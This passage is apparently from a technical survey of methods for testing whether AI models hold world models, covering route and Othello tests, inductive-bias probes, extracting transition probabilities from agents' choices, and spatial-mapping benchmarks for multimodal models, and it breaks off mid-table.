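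For the compression test, the experimenters picked an intersection and a destination at random, then traced two different routes of equal length backwards from the intersection. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the model rejected even one turn. For the distinction test, they compared 1,000 pairs of different states.

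| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

(The figures for legal turns are rounded. No model was perfect.)

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but for half the states it treated two routes to the same place as leading to different places. This failure appeared only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues looked one turn ahead, the same model scored 100% on compression, the test of whether it treats such routes as equivalent.

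They then tested whether these scores mattered in practice. While a model was producing a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached, as if a street were closed. With random detours at 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's rate of legal routes fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% with detours at 10% of turns, and to zero at 50%. The random-walk model, which had done best on the metrics, was also the most robust. It still produced legal routes 97% of the time with random detours at half of the turns, and 74% with detours at three quarters of them. The latter figure was 51% when each detour was instead the legal turn that the model ranked lowest.

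The shortest-path model was trained only on shortest routes, so any detour took it outside its training data. An accurate map would have been enough for it to recover, so its failure suggests that its map was inaccurate. But a model with an accurate map would also make illegal turns if it lost track of its current street, and the detour test cannot distinguish this from an inaccurate map.

The scores also depend on training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after one. Their standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression and produced legal routes 85% of the time with detours at three quarters of the turns. Also training a transformer to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

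A model can also pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models of the board game Othello that had looked about equally good on earlier diagnostics. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, and detours hardly affected it. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same measures, and detours at 1% of moves cut the share of its games that were fully legal from 100% to 66%.

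### Drawing the map a model implies

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each model's routes implied. Their procedure keeps the intersections in their real positions and adds streets as the routes require them:

1. Take a route that the model generated and follow it turn by turn from its origin.
2. If the real map has a street in the stated direction, add that street and follow it.
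3. If it does not, add a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one from which the rest of the route can continue longest.
4. If the limits on a street's length or on the number of streets per intersection leave no option, give up on the route.

The procedure is lenient because it adds a false street only when the model's route requires one. Even so, the map it built from 6,400 routes by the random-walk model was a tangle. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others passed over neighbouring streets. When streets were limited to half a mile in length and four per intersection, the procedure failed on 1,987 of the routes.

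To test whether scattered slips could have produced the same tangle, the experimenters took correct routes and changed one random direction in about 20% of them, the same share that the model had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so scattered slips do not explain the result. However, if a model loses its place, its mistakes will cluster, and the procedure will turn each cluster into streets that the model may not represent anywhere. The drawing therefore summarises the model's errors, not necessarily its internal map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later found in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk model does contain a faithful map.

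### What else affects the scores

The threshold $\epsilon$ has a large effect. If it is low, the model accepts more moves, so histories look more alike whether or not they end in the same state. Vafa and colleagues varied it for the random-walk model:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

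The paper concludes that the model is incoherent at every threshold, and no row is perfect. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the model comes much closer to passing than its headline compression score of 0.50 suggests. A tester should therefore report results at a range of thresholds.

Low probability is also an imperfect sign that a model represents a move as impossible. A model trained on shortest paths should assign almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because no taxi in its training data made one. The test counts that turn as rejected, so part of the shortest-path model's low distinction recall may reflect how taxis usually drive rather than a mistake about where the streets are.

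The compression score also depends on the length of the continuation, because one rejected turn is enough to fail a pair. Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The random-walk model's compression score was 0.983 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than sixty.

The hardest restriction to remove is that the world must be a finite automaton. Its states are finite and exact, so a tester can bring a model to the same state twice, and each move has one outcome, so a history determines the state it leads to. A robot never stands in precisely the same spot twice, and the same push may open a door one day but not the next. Moves also no longer divide into legal and illegal, because a robot can always send the command to drive forward, even when it is facing a wall. Finally, the tester has to know the automaton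 in advance. Vafa and colleagues suspect that compression and distinction carry over to richer worlds, but they left that to later work.

### Testing what a model learns from a few examples

Compression and distinction measure a model on the task it already performs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a model adapts to new tasks. A model's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some kinds of rule over others when it generalises from a few examples. If a network groups histories by the cell they end in, it should also generalise by cell when it learns something new about the corridor.

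Unlike the probes described earlier, their *inductive bias probe* retrains the whole model, many times over:

1. The tester specifies the world model to test for, as a function $\phi$ that maps each history to a state.
2. The tester gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, and builds a dataset of 100 histories with the labels of the states they end in.
3. A copy of the model trains briefly on this dataset $D$, which gives a prediction function $\hat m_D$.
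4. The tester records the copy's predictions for new histories, and repeats the process with new labels until there are 100 datasets.

The labels mean nothing, so the tester looks at which histories get the same prediction. The inductive bias towards *respecting state* (R-IB) is how often two histories that end in the same state do so:

$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb{E}_{X_i,X_j,D}\big[\mathbf 1\{\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\}\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big]$$

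The inductive bias towards *distinguishing state* (D-IB) is how often two histories that end in different states get different predictions:

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\mathbb{E}_{X_i,X_j,D}\big[\mathbf 1\{\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\}\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big]$$

Suppose one dataset labels the left and right cells 1 and the middle cell 0. A copy with a high R-IB gives the same answer for "east" and for "east, east, west", since both end in the middle cell. Across many labellings, a copy with a high D-IB does not keep giving the left and middle cells the same answer. As with compression, a model that always predicted 1 would get a perfect R-IB, so neither score is informative alone. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so the published scores are rescaled to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

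Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to Othello and to a "lattice", the corridor with up to five cells and an extra move for staying put. They tested several kinds of network, including transformers, LSTMs (a recurrent design) and Mamba-2 (a newer design that also carries a running state). For comparison, they gave the same small datasets to networks with no earlier training.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
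|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

Every pretrained network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the five-cell lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet the transformer respected state only moderately well on the lattice. In Othello, training it to predict moves did not change its R-IB but lowered its D-IB, so it became more likely to treat different boards as the same.

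Vafa and colleagues found that, on both games, all the networks lumped different boards together more when the boards had the same legal next moves. For the transformer on Othello, D-IB was 0.458 for these pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal next moves. The networks seem to sort histories partly by which moves are legal next, which is what training on next moves rewards. The Connect-4 example exposes the same weakness.

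A network with a low score may still have learned something about the state. In another experiment, the networks had to learn which player had more tiles on the Othello board. The pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%, although their R-IB scores were almost identical. Across networks, however, better inductive bias scores correlated with better performance on this task and two similar ones, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97.

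### Planets and the wrong law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how they move next, so these make up the state.

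Such a state is continuous, and two orbits hardly ever share it exactly. The probe therefore replaces "same prediction" with a measure of closeness:

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

The tester calculates the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and checks whether the transformer and the oracle group the same orbits together. The transformer's groupings did not match the oracle's. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

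The experimenters then trained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. For one sample of solar systems, the best fit was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance, and each of the other four samples gave a different formula. The same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples from the predictions of an oracle with access to the true state, so the search method does not explain the model's wrong formulas.

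In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the model received its data. The original transformer got each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. They trained transformers on plain numbers instead. When a transformer could see only the two latest positions, a linear probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.999). With 100 positions, the probe read the force less accurately (about 0.9) but could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. That transformer had apparently learned Kepler's geometry, and over long stretches it predicted better than the Newtonian, two-position transformer.

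This experiment did not repeat the inductive bias probe, and its task was easier because the sun's mass never varied. It still shows that the 2025 result applies to one design, not to transformers in general. It also shows a limit of any test that looks for a world model the tester has chosen in advance. A network that organises orbits by their ellipses would fail a test for Newtonian state, even though it represents the orbits accurately.

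### Adapting the tests to an agent with sensors

The detour test needs the least change. The tester replaces some of the robot's actions with other safe ones and records whether the robot still reaches its goal, much as Déletang and colleagues pushed their agents across a corridor. The other tests need new definitions of "same state" and "accepts".

Two histories are equivalent only if they allow the robot to make the same predictions, so ending in the same position is not enough. If one route to the hall passes the mug and the other does not, the robot learns different things and should act differently afterwards. *AI in a vat* (2025) shows that grouping histories that give the same predictions of future observations for the same actions yields the smallest possible predictive world model. This result is roughly analogous to the Myhill–Nerode theorem for automata, but applies to systems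 with chance and hidden states.

Exact equality is too strict for noisy sensors, so the tester also needs a distance. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, compares two histories $h$ and $h'$ by letting a fixed family $\Pi$ of simple controllers take over after each one:

$$d(h,h')=\max_{\pi\in\Pi} W_1\big(P^\pi(\text{future observations}\mid h),\;P^\pi(\text{future observations}\mid h')\big)$$

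Here $W_1$ measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Two histories count as equivalent if no controller in the family can make their futures differ by more than a chosen distance. Nixon's theory covers only finite sets of observations, so a tester would first have to reduce camera images to a few facts, such as which room is in view and whether its door is open.

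For the distinction test, the answer must not be visible in the current image. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) applies this test to models that predict what a phone's screen will show next. It uses 800 pairs of histories from real Android apps in which the screen and the next action are identical but the hidden state differs. For example, two people may paste into the same empty box after copying different text. A model given only the screen has to make the same prediction for both, so it cannot get both right. Supplying the full history fixed only a limited share of the failures, while supplying the correct hidden state fixed most of them. An equivalent test for a robot would use a closed bedroom door that looks the same on two runs, after the robot has watched somebody lock it on one of them.

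The test that replaces acceptance depends on what the agent outputs. If it can predict observations, the tester can compare its predictions for "push the door" on the two runs. If it only outputs actions, the tester has to compare the actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) treats two histories as equivalent for an agent when it would act the same way whatever it observed next. So the tester can show the robot the same later images after two histories that should be equivalent and check whether its actions match. Some mismatch is normal because many policies choose at random between equally good actions. The tester can repeat a single history several times to see how much mismatch to expect. Matching actions after different histories prove little unless the goal requires different actions. For example, if the histories differ only in whether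 the bedroom door is locked, a robot on its way to the kitchen can ignore the door, so the goal should be to fetch something from the bedroom.

The inductive bias probe can use labels that depend on the robot's surroundings, such as whether the robot is within two metres of its charger. Some test pairs should show the same place from two directions, and others should show two places that look alike, so that a network can't do well by sorting images by appearance. Retraining a large robot policy a hundred times is expensive, and outsiders cannot retrain most commercial models. A good score would show only that the network readily learns rules about the state, and it might still not use the state to choose its actions.

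## Recovering a world model from the agent's choices

A tester without access to an agent's weights can still learn about its world model by giving it goals and observing its choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this works for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. Such an agent's policy contains enough information to estimate how likely each action is to have each result, whatever the agent's architecture or training. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent needs a world model, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to the world without one.

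### What the theorem says

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as one of its inputs, so the same agent can pursue many goals. The simplest goals in the theorem are to reach a particular state, or to take a particular action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these as subgoals, either in sequence ("reach the bedroom door, then push it") or as alternatives ("fix the machine or find an engineer"). The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

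The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It satisfies a *regret bound* with failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal $\psi$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance:

$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi')$$

If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 60% of the time, a robot with $\delta=0.1$ has to achieve it at least 54% of the time.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The effects of actions never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. This last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as breaking a mug.

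Let $p$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If a policy that never randomises satisfies the regret bound for all goals up to depth $d>1$, it determines an estimate of $p$ whose error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table of these estimates is the world model. It covers the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues' definition leaves out.

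### Ten pushes at a sticking door

Suppose the bedroom door sticks, so that a push opens it 70% of the time, and it swings shut again afterwards. To find out whether the robot's policy reflects the 70%, the tester gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left first, then push the door ten times and have it open *at most* $k$ times.
- Turn right first, then push the door ten times and have it open *more than* $k$ times.

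The first turn commits the robot to one alternative, so the tester doesn't need to watch the pushes. The goal has a depth of 21, because each push adds two subgoals (push the door, then get the required result) and the turn adds one.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
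| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The extraction algorithm raises $k$ until the agent's choice switches, here at $k^*=7$. It then estimates the probability as $(k^*-\tfrac12)/n$, where $n$ is the number of attempts, which gives 0.65. The proof of the bound above uses $k^*/n$ instead, which gives 0.70. Ten pushes don't allow a more precise estimate, because the best robot switches at seven for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome completes the table.

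An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. At $k=7$, turning right is about 62% as likely to succeed as turning left, so a robot with a failure rate below 0.38 still has to turn left. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at six, seven or eight.

The proof follows the same steps for any transition:

1. The robot can always get back to the door eventually, so its best chance of success depends only on the results of the pushes.
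2. The number of openings $X$ in $n$ pushes follows a binomial distribution, where each push succeeds with probability $p$. The best chances of achieving the two alternatives are therefore $P(X\le k)$ and $P(X>k)$.
3. The regret bound forbids the robot to choose an alternative that is much less likely to succeed than the other. At the switch, $P(X\le k^*)$ and $P(X\ge k^*)$ must therefore both be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$.
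4. If $\delta=0$, this makes $k^*$ the median of the distribution, which is within one of the mean, $np$. For other values of $\delta$, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, gives $|k^*-np|\le\sqrt{np(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$. Dividing by $n$ and substituting $d=2n+1$ gives the theorem.

Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 for the door, the tester needs goals with 84 pushes if the robot is perfect, and 840 if its failure rate is 0.9. Rare outcomes are harder to detect. If a push jams the door 1% of the time, "no jams" is the better bet in any goal with fewer than 69 pushes, so a robot could do perfectly on shallower goals of this kind without having learned that the door can jam.

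### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of a *myopic* agent, which only pursues goals that its next action can achieve, may reveal nothing about these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If pushing the door is more likely to open it than waiting, an optimal myopic robot pushes it, whether pushing works 70% or 90% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

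This result explains what was wrong with the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which states that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Under the theorem's definitions, a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model. Even reliable success on tasks that require only one well-chosen action is therefore weak evidence of a world model.

### What the experiments recovered

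Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and the experimenters trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They used a simpler version of the algorithm, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

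| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond depth 50, deeper goals hardly helped, but more experience still did. Presumably most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned, which deeper goals cannot correct. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still worked fairly well because their average failure rate was low.

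However, these agents had explicit world models. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose between the alternatives, and the algorithm inferred the probabilities from those choices. This shows that the procedure can recover a world model when the agent has one, but not what it would find in a vision-language-action model, which has no explicit table of transition probabilities.

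### Agents that randomise or cannot see the whole state

Real robots rarely see the whole state, and many policies choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomises, the tester records how often it turns each way and finds the largest $k$ at which it turns right at least as often as left. The error is then at most

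$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For ten pushes at the sticking door and $\delta=0$, this bound is 0.32, compared with 0.14 for an agent that never randomises. The failure rate must also be below one half. A robot that chooses its first turn by coin toss can always get at least half the best possible chance of success, so its choices need not depend on the door.

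Cifuentes proved that the same bound holds when the agent cannot see the whole state, even if every state looks identical to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. A robot in total darkness can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, and may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. It needs to know about the door only when it chooses its first turn. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about whether a robot can keep track of where it is.

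In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) addresses that question by having the agent bet on its future observations. Suppose the robot may have seen somebody lock the bedroom door, which looks the same locked or unlocked. It must bet on whether a push will open the door, and the chance is 10% if it saw the door being locked and 90% if it didn't. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way, so it wins only 50% of the time on average, when it could have won 90%. Nayebi turns this into a general bound, which implies that an agent that does well on such bets must have a memory that distinguishes histories calling for opposite, confident predictions.

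Even perfect betting does not reveal the robot's probability estimates, because it would bet on the door opening whether it put the chance at 60% or 90%. To recover an estimate, the tester can offer a choice between betting on the door and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the robot chooses the door over a 65% lottery but chooses a 75% lottery over the door, its estimate must lie between 65% and 75%.

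Some facts about an environment can't be recovered even from a perfect table of its transition probabilities. Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time, and so does pulling. In one world, a hidden coin flip decides whether the door will open, and pushing and pulling would have the same result. In another, pushing works exactly when pulling would have failed. Both worlds have the same transition probabilities, so a robot whose push has failed couldn't use the table to work out whether pulling would have worked.

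### Whether real agents qualify, and what extraction costs

The vision-language-action models that fetched salad dressing whatever the instruction said would fail this test, because a policy that ignores its goal makes the same first move for every $k$ and so never switches its choice. Agents built on language models can understand the question, but ordinary robot benchmarks don't include goals such as having a door open at most seven times in ten, so success at household tasks doesn't establish the regret bound for goals of this kind. An agent may also choose wrongly because it made an arithmetic error, not because it doesn't know how the door behaves.

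Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that the bound's requirements are too demanding for any realistic agent. They proved that a suboptimal policy that never randomises and responds only to the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that loses 1% of its remaining chance of success at each subgoal has lost half its original chance by depth 69. This doesn't contradict the bound, which holds for a given depth and failure rate. But it weakens the claim that greater depth can make up for frequent failure, because an agent's failure rate is likely to rise as goals get deeper.

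The requirement can be relaxed in two ways. Nayebi showed that a low *average* failure rate over the diagnostic goals is enough, but this limits only the average error in the recovered probabilities. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. Their algorithm has the agent choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes, and uses the agent's choices to calculate a range for the probability. It certifies the transition if the true value falls inside that range. In a maze with 625 cells, agents succeeded when the experimenters put a key and a door at certified transitions, but often went round in circles when they had to reach a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

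The tester needs to know the true probability to certify an estimate, so certified estimates are more accurate than the rest partly because of how the method works. The method is still useful in a simulator, where the tester has the ground truth and wants to know which parts of it the agent has learned. But it cannot discover facts about an environment that nobody has measured.

The number of questions is also a problem. The proof requires only about $n$ goals per transition, but a maze with 625 cells and five actions has almost two million combinations of state, action and outcome. With 100 attempts per goal, trying every $k$ would take about 195 million questions. If the agent switches only once, a binary search for the switch would reduce this to about 14 million. A tester who already knows that most moves between distant cells are impossible could skip those. For a robot with cameras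 and continuous movement, though, testing is practical only for a few important transitions, such as whether a push opens a door.

The goals can also become very large. In formal logic, the ten-push goal lists all 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures. Cifuentes proved that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the probability, such as "the door opens three times in a row" or "the door fails to open once". If the door's true probability of opening is 0.7, three openings in a row (34%) are more likely than one failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are not. Varying the lengths of the two runs gives an estimate of the probability whose error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

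### Recoverable information and a model the agent consults

The conference proceedings list the paper under a different title, *General agents need world models* (2025). The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, although "need" suggests that the agent relies on one. Richens and colleagues say they have not proved that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

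A robot could pass the test by storing one number for each transition, the value of $k$ at which to switch. The 7 it stored for the bedroom door would roughly encode the true probability, so the robot could not pass without having that information. But it might never use that number when deciding whether to fetch a mug from the bedroom or look for one in the kitchen.

An agent is less likely to have memorised its answers as the range of goals grows. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer to each. An agent that does well on new combinations of subgoals probably works out its answers from something more compact. This suggests that the agent consults a model, but the theorem does not prove that it does, because the proof uses only the small set of diagnostic goals.

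*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) identifies a related limitation of theorems that recover a world model by giving a policy different goals and comparing its choices. An agent that is not explicitly given a goal and has to infer its situation from experience must carry any world model in its memory. Comparing choices across many separate goals does not show what is in the agent's memory on a particular run.

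A model of the environment also differs from a model of the agent's usual interaction with it. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* illustrates this with a hidden coin that an agent can toss again or leave alone. The agent sees the result only through a noisy sensor. Predicting what happens after any sequence of actions requires infinitely many states, because each further look at the same coin slightly changes the estimated odds of heads. But if the agent always tosses again after at most two looks, a finite model can predict what happens. A tester who only watches this routine could mistake a model of the routine for a model of the coin. The either-or goals help avoid this mistake because they require actions that the agent might not otherwise take.

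The recovered table also needs checking against the real environment. Lu and colleagues proved that when an agent fails at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts consistently with its own mistaken model, their algorithm recovers that model, including its errors. A tester can then compare the recovered model with the real environment to see what the agent has got wrong.

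The method can also miss a model that the agent has. If a robot accurately represents how often the door sticks but plans badly, its choices may switch in the wrong place or not at all, whereas a probe of its activations might still find the correct probability. Researchers would still need to intervene on the robot's internal state to show that it uses that probability.

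## Asking the agent to report its map and its predictions

Inferring an agent's world model from its choices can take millions of questions. If the agent is built on a language model, a tester can also ask it to write down the layout of a flat or predict what will happen if it pushes a door. One answer can cover a dozen objects. But what the agent reports may differ from whatever guides its actions.

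### Exploring without a task

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) places multimodal models in simulated flats, where their only goal is to learn the layout in as few steps as possible. The standard flat has three connected rooms, each six squares by six, with four objects per room. The model is given the number of rooms and the names of the objects in advance. It can turn, walk to an object it can see, or look at whatever lies within a 90-degree view. It decides when to stop, up to a limit of 20 steps.

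Every flat has a text version and an image version with the same layout. When the model looks in the text version, it gets a description such as "chair is front-left and near". In the image version, it gets a rendered picture, along with reference pictures that show what one unit of distance looks like and which side of each object is its front. A model that does well with text but badly with pictures probably has more trouble seeing than reasoning about space.

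At each step, the tester asks the model for a map, a structured list of the objects it has seen with their coordinates and the directions they face. After the exploration, the tester asks nine types of question. Five are *route* questions, which are about paths and viewpoints. For example, the model must say where the sofa would be if it went back to the start, walked to the lamp and turned right. The other four are *survey* questions, which require knowing the overall layout. In one, the model must give the order in which the objects would pass in front of it during a full turn if the walls were invisible. The model writes its own answers instead of picking from a list, which makes guessing harder.

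### Scoring the written map

The score for positions is

$$\text{position score}=\frac{K}{N}\,e^{-\mathrm{RMSE}/L}$$

where $K$ is the number of objects on the map and $N$ the number in the flat. RMSE is the root-mean-square distance between the mapped and true positions, and $L$ is the root-mean-square distance of all the objects from the map's origin, which is where the model started. Dividing by $L$ makes an error of one metre count for less in a large flat.

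Suppose the flat contains a mug, a lamp, a sofa and a bed, and the robot's map shows three of them. If RMSE is 1 and $L$ is 4, the score is $0.75\times e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.58. This score rewards guessing, because the robot would raise it by placing the fourth object anywhere within about 3.9 units of its true position. The score also doesn't show whether the robot never saw the fourth object or saw it and left it off the map.

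Zhang and colleagues report several measures:

- *Correctness* is the average of three scores for the final map: the position score, the share of pairs of objects in the right direction from each other, and the share of objects facing the right way.
- *Perception* compares a separate map of the current view with the truth, counting only objects that have just come into view for the first time.
- *Stability* checks each object the model has already seen, at every later step, and asks whether its entry is at least as accurate as it was one step earlier.
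- *Self-tracking* compares the model's own position and heading, as its map implies them, with the true ones.
- *Uncertainty* tests whether the model can tell what it has not yet observed. The tester shows it a plan of the flat without the objects and marks a set of points, and the model picks the ones it has not seen. The F1 score balances the share of its picks that are right against the share of unseen points it finds.

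A further measure checks whether the map of the current view agrees with the overall map written at the same step.

### Text, pictures and who does the exploring

A model may give wrong answers because it explored badly or because it reasoned badly about what it saw. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues also wrote simple programs that explore the flats, and gave the models the programs' logs. The program for the image version turns all the way round in each room before moving on. The program for the text version also works out which object's position is least certain and moves to where it can reduce that uncertainty most. The table gives average accuracy on the nine types of question.

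| | Text, own exploration | Text, program's log | Pictures, own exploration | Pictures, program's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| People | 86.7 | not tested | 96.4 | not tested |

The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, who each worked through a handful of flats. Still, the people did better with pictures than with text, and every model did worse. With protractors and compasses, the people reached 99% in both versions.

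The models did better with the programs' logs than with their own exploration. In the text version, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% with the log of the simpler program, which takes only about nine steps, compared with 72.0% after 11.4 steps of its own. The extra information collected by the more careful program therefore does not seem to fully explain the gap. GPT-5.2 tended to head straight for each new door and leave the current room half explored. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked around first, and its score dropped less when it explored for itself.

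Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap between an agent's own exploration and scripted exploration widens as flats get larger. It widened for GPT-5.2 in both the text and picture versions, and for Gemini 3 Pro in the picture version. But for Gemini 3 Pro in the text version, it shrank from 6.1 points with two rooms to 3.5 with four.

The written maps give some idea of what went wrong:

| Measure (%) | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, pictures | Gemini 3 Pro, pictures |
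|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of final map | 80.0 | 81.4 | 32.2 | 52.1 |
| Perception, position | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Perception, facing | 100 | 99.9 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Stability, position | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Self-tracking, position | 86.7 | 85.2 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| Uncertainty | 64.5 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 70.2 |

The clearest weakness is judging from a picture which way an object faces. There are only four possible directions, so GPT-5.2's score of 33.5% is not much better than guessing. This weakness also explains why both models scored under 40% on questions that asked them to take an object's point of view, even when given the program's log.

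The evidence that maps decay over time is weaker. GPT-5.2 placed newly seen objects fairly well in pictures (72.4%), but its final maps scored only 42.0% for position. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model overwrites correct entries with wrong ones. Overwriting may well contribute, but the final score also falls when the model never sees an object, and the final map requires the model to know where it stood at each step. The stability score counts any change for the worse, however small, so an entry that shifts slightly but stays roughly correct will often fail. In the text version, stability was below 70% for both models even though their final maps were good.

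### Newer models in similar tests

These results describe models from late 2025. Two later studies tested newer models in similar ways, although neither repeated the experiment itself.

La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, had models explore simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools during an evacuation alarm and then choose the safest room for people to gather in. Gemini 4 Argon entered nearly every room. Of the objects each model had seen, Gemini 4 Argon's final maps put 88% in the right room, GPT-6 Sol's 59% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 43%. To save money, La Malfa and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon, so all three might do better in normal use.

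*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of 72 real indoor scenes. Each model chose its own path of up to 40 steps and could see only its starting view and the eight most recent images. The study then gave the same model two other sets of views, one from a random walk and one from the shortest route that shows all the relevant objects.

| | Own exploration | Random walk, all images kept | Random walk, eight latest images | Shortest route |
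|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 89.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 86.9 |

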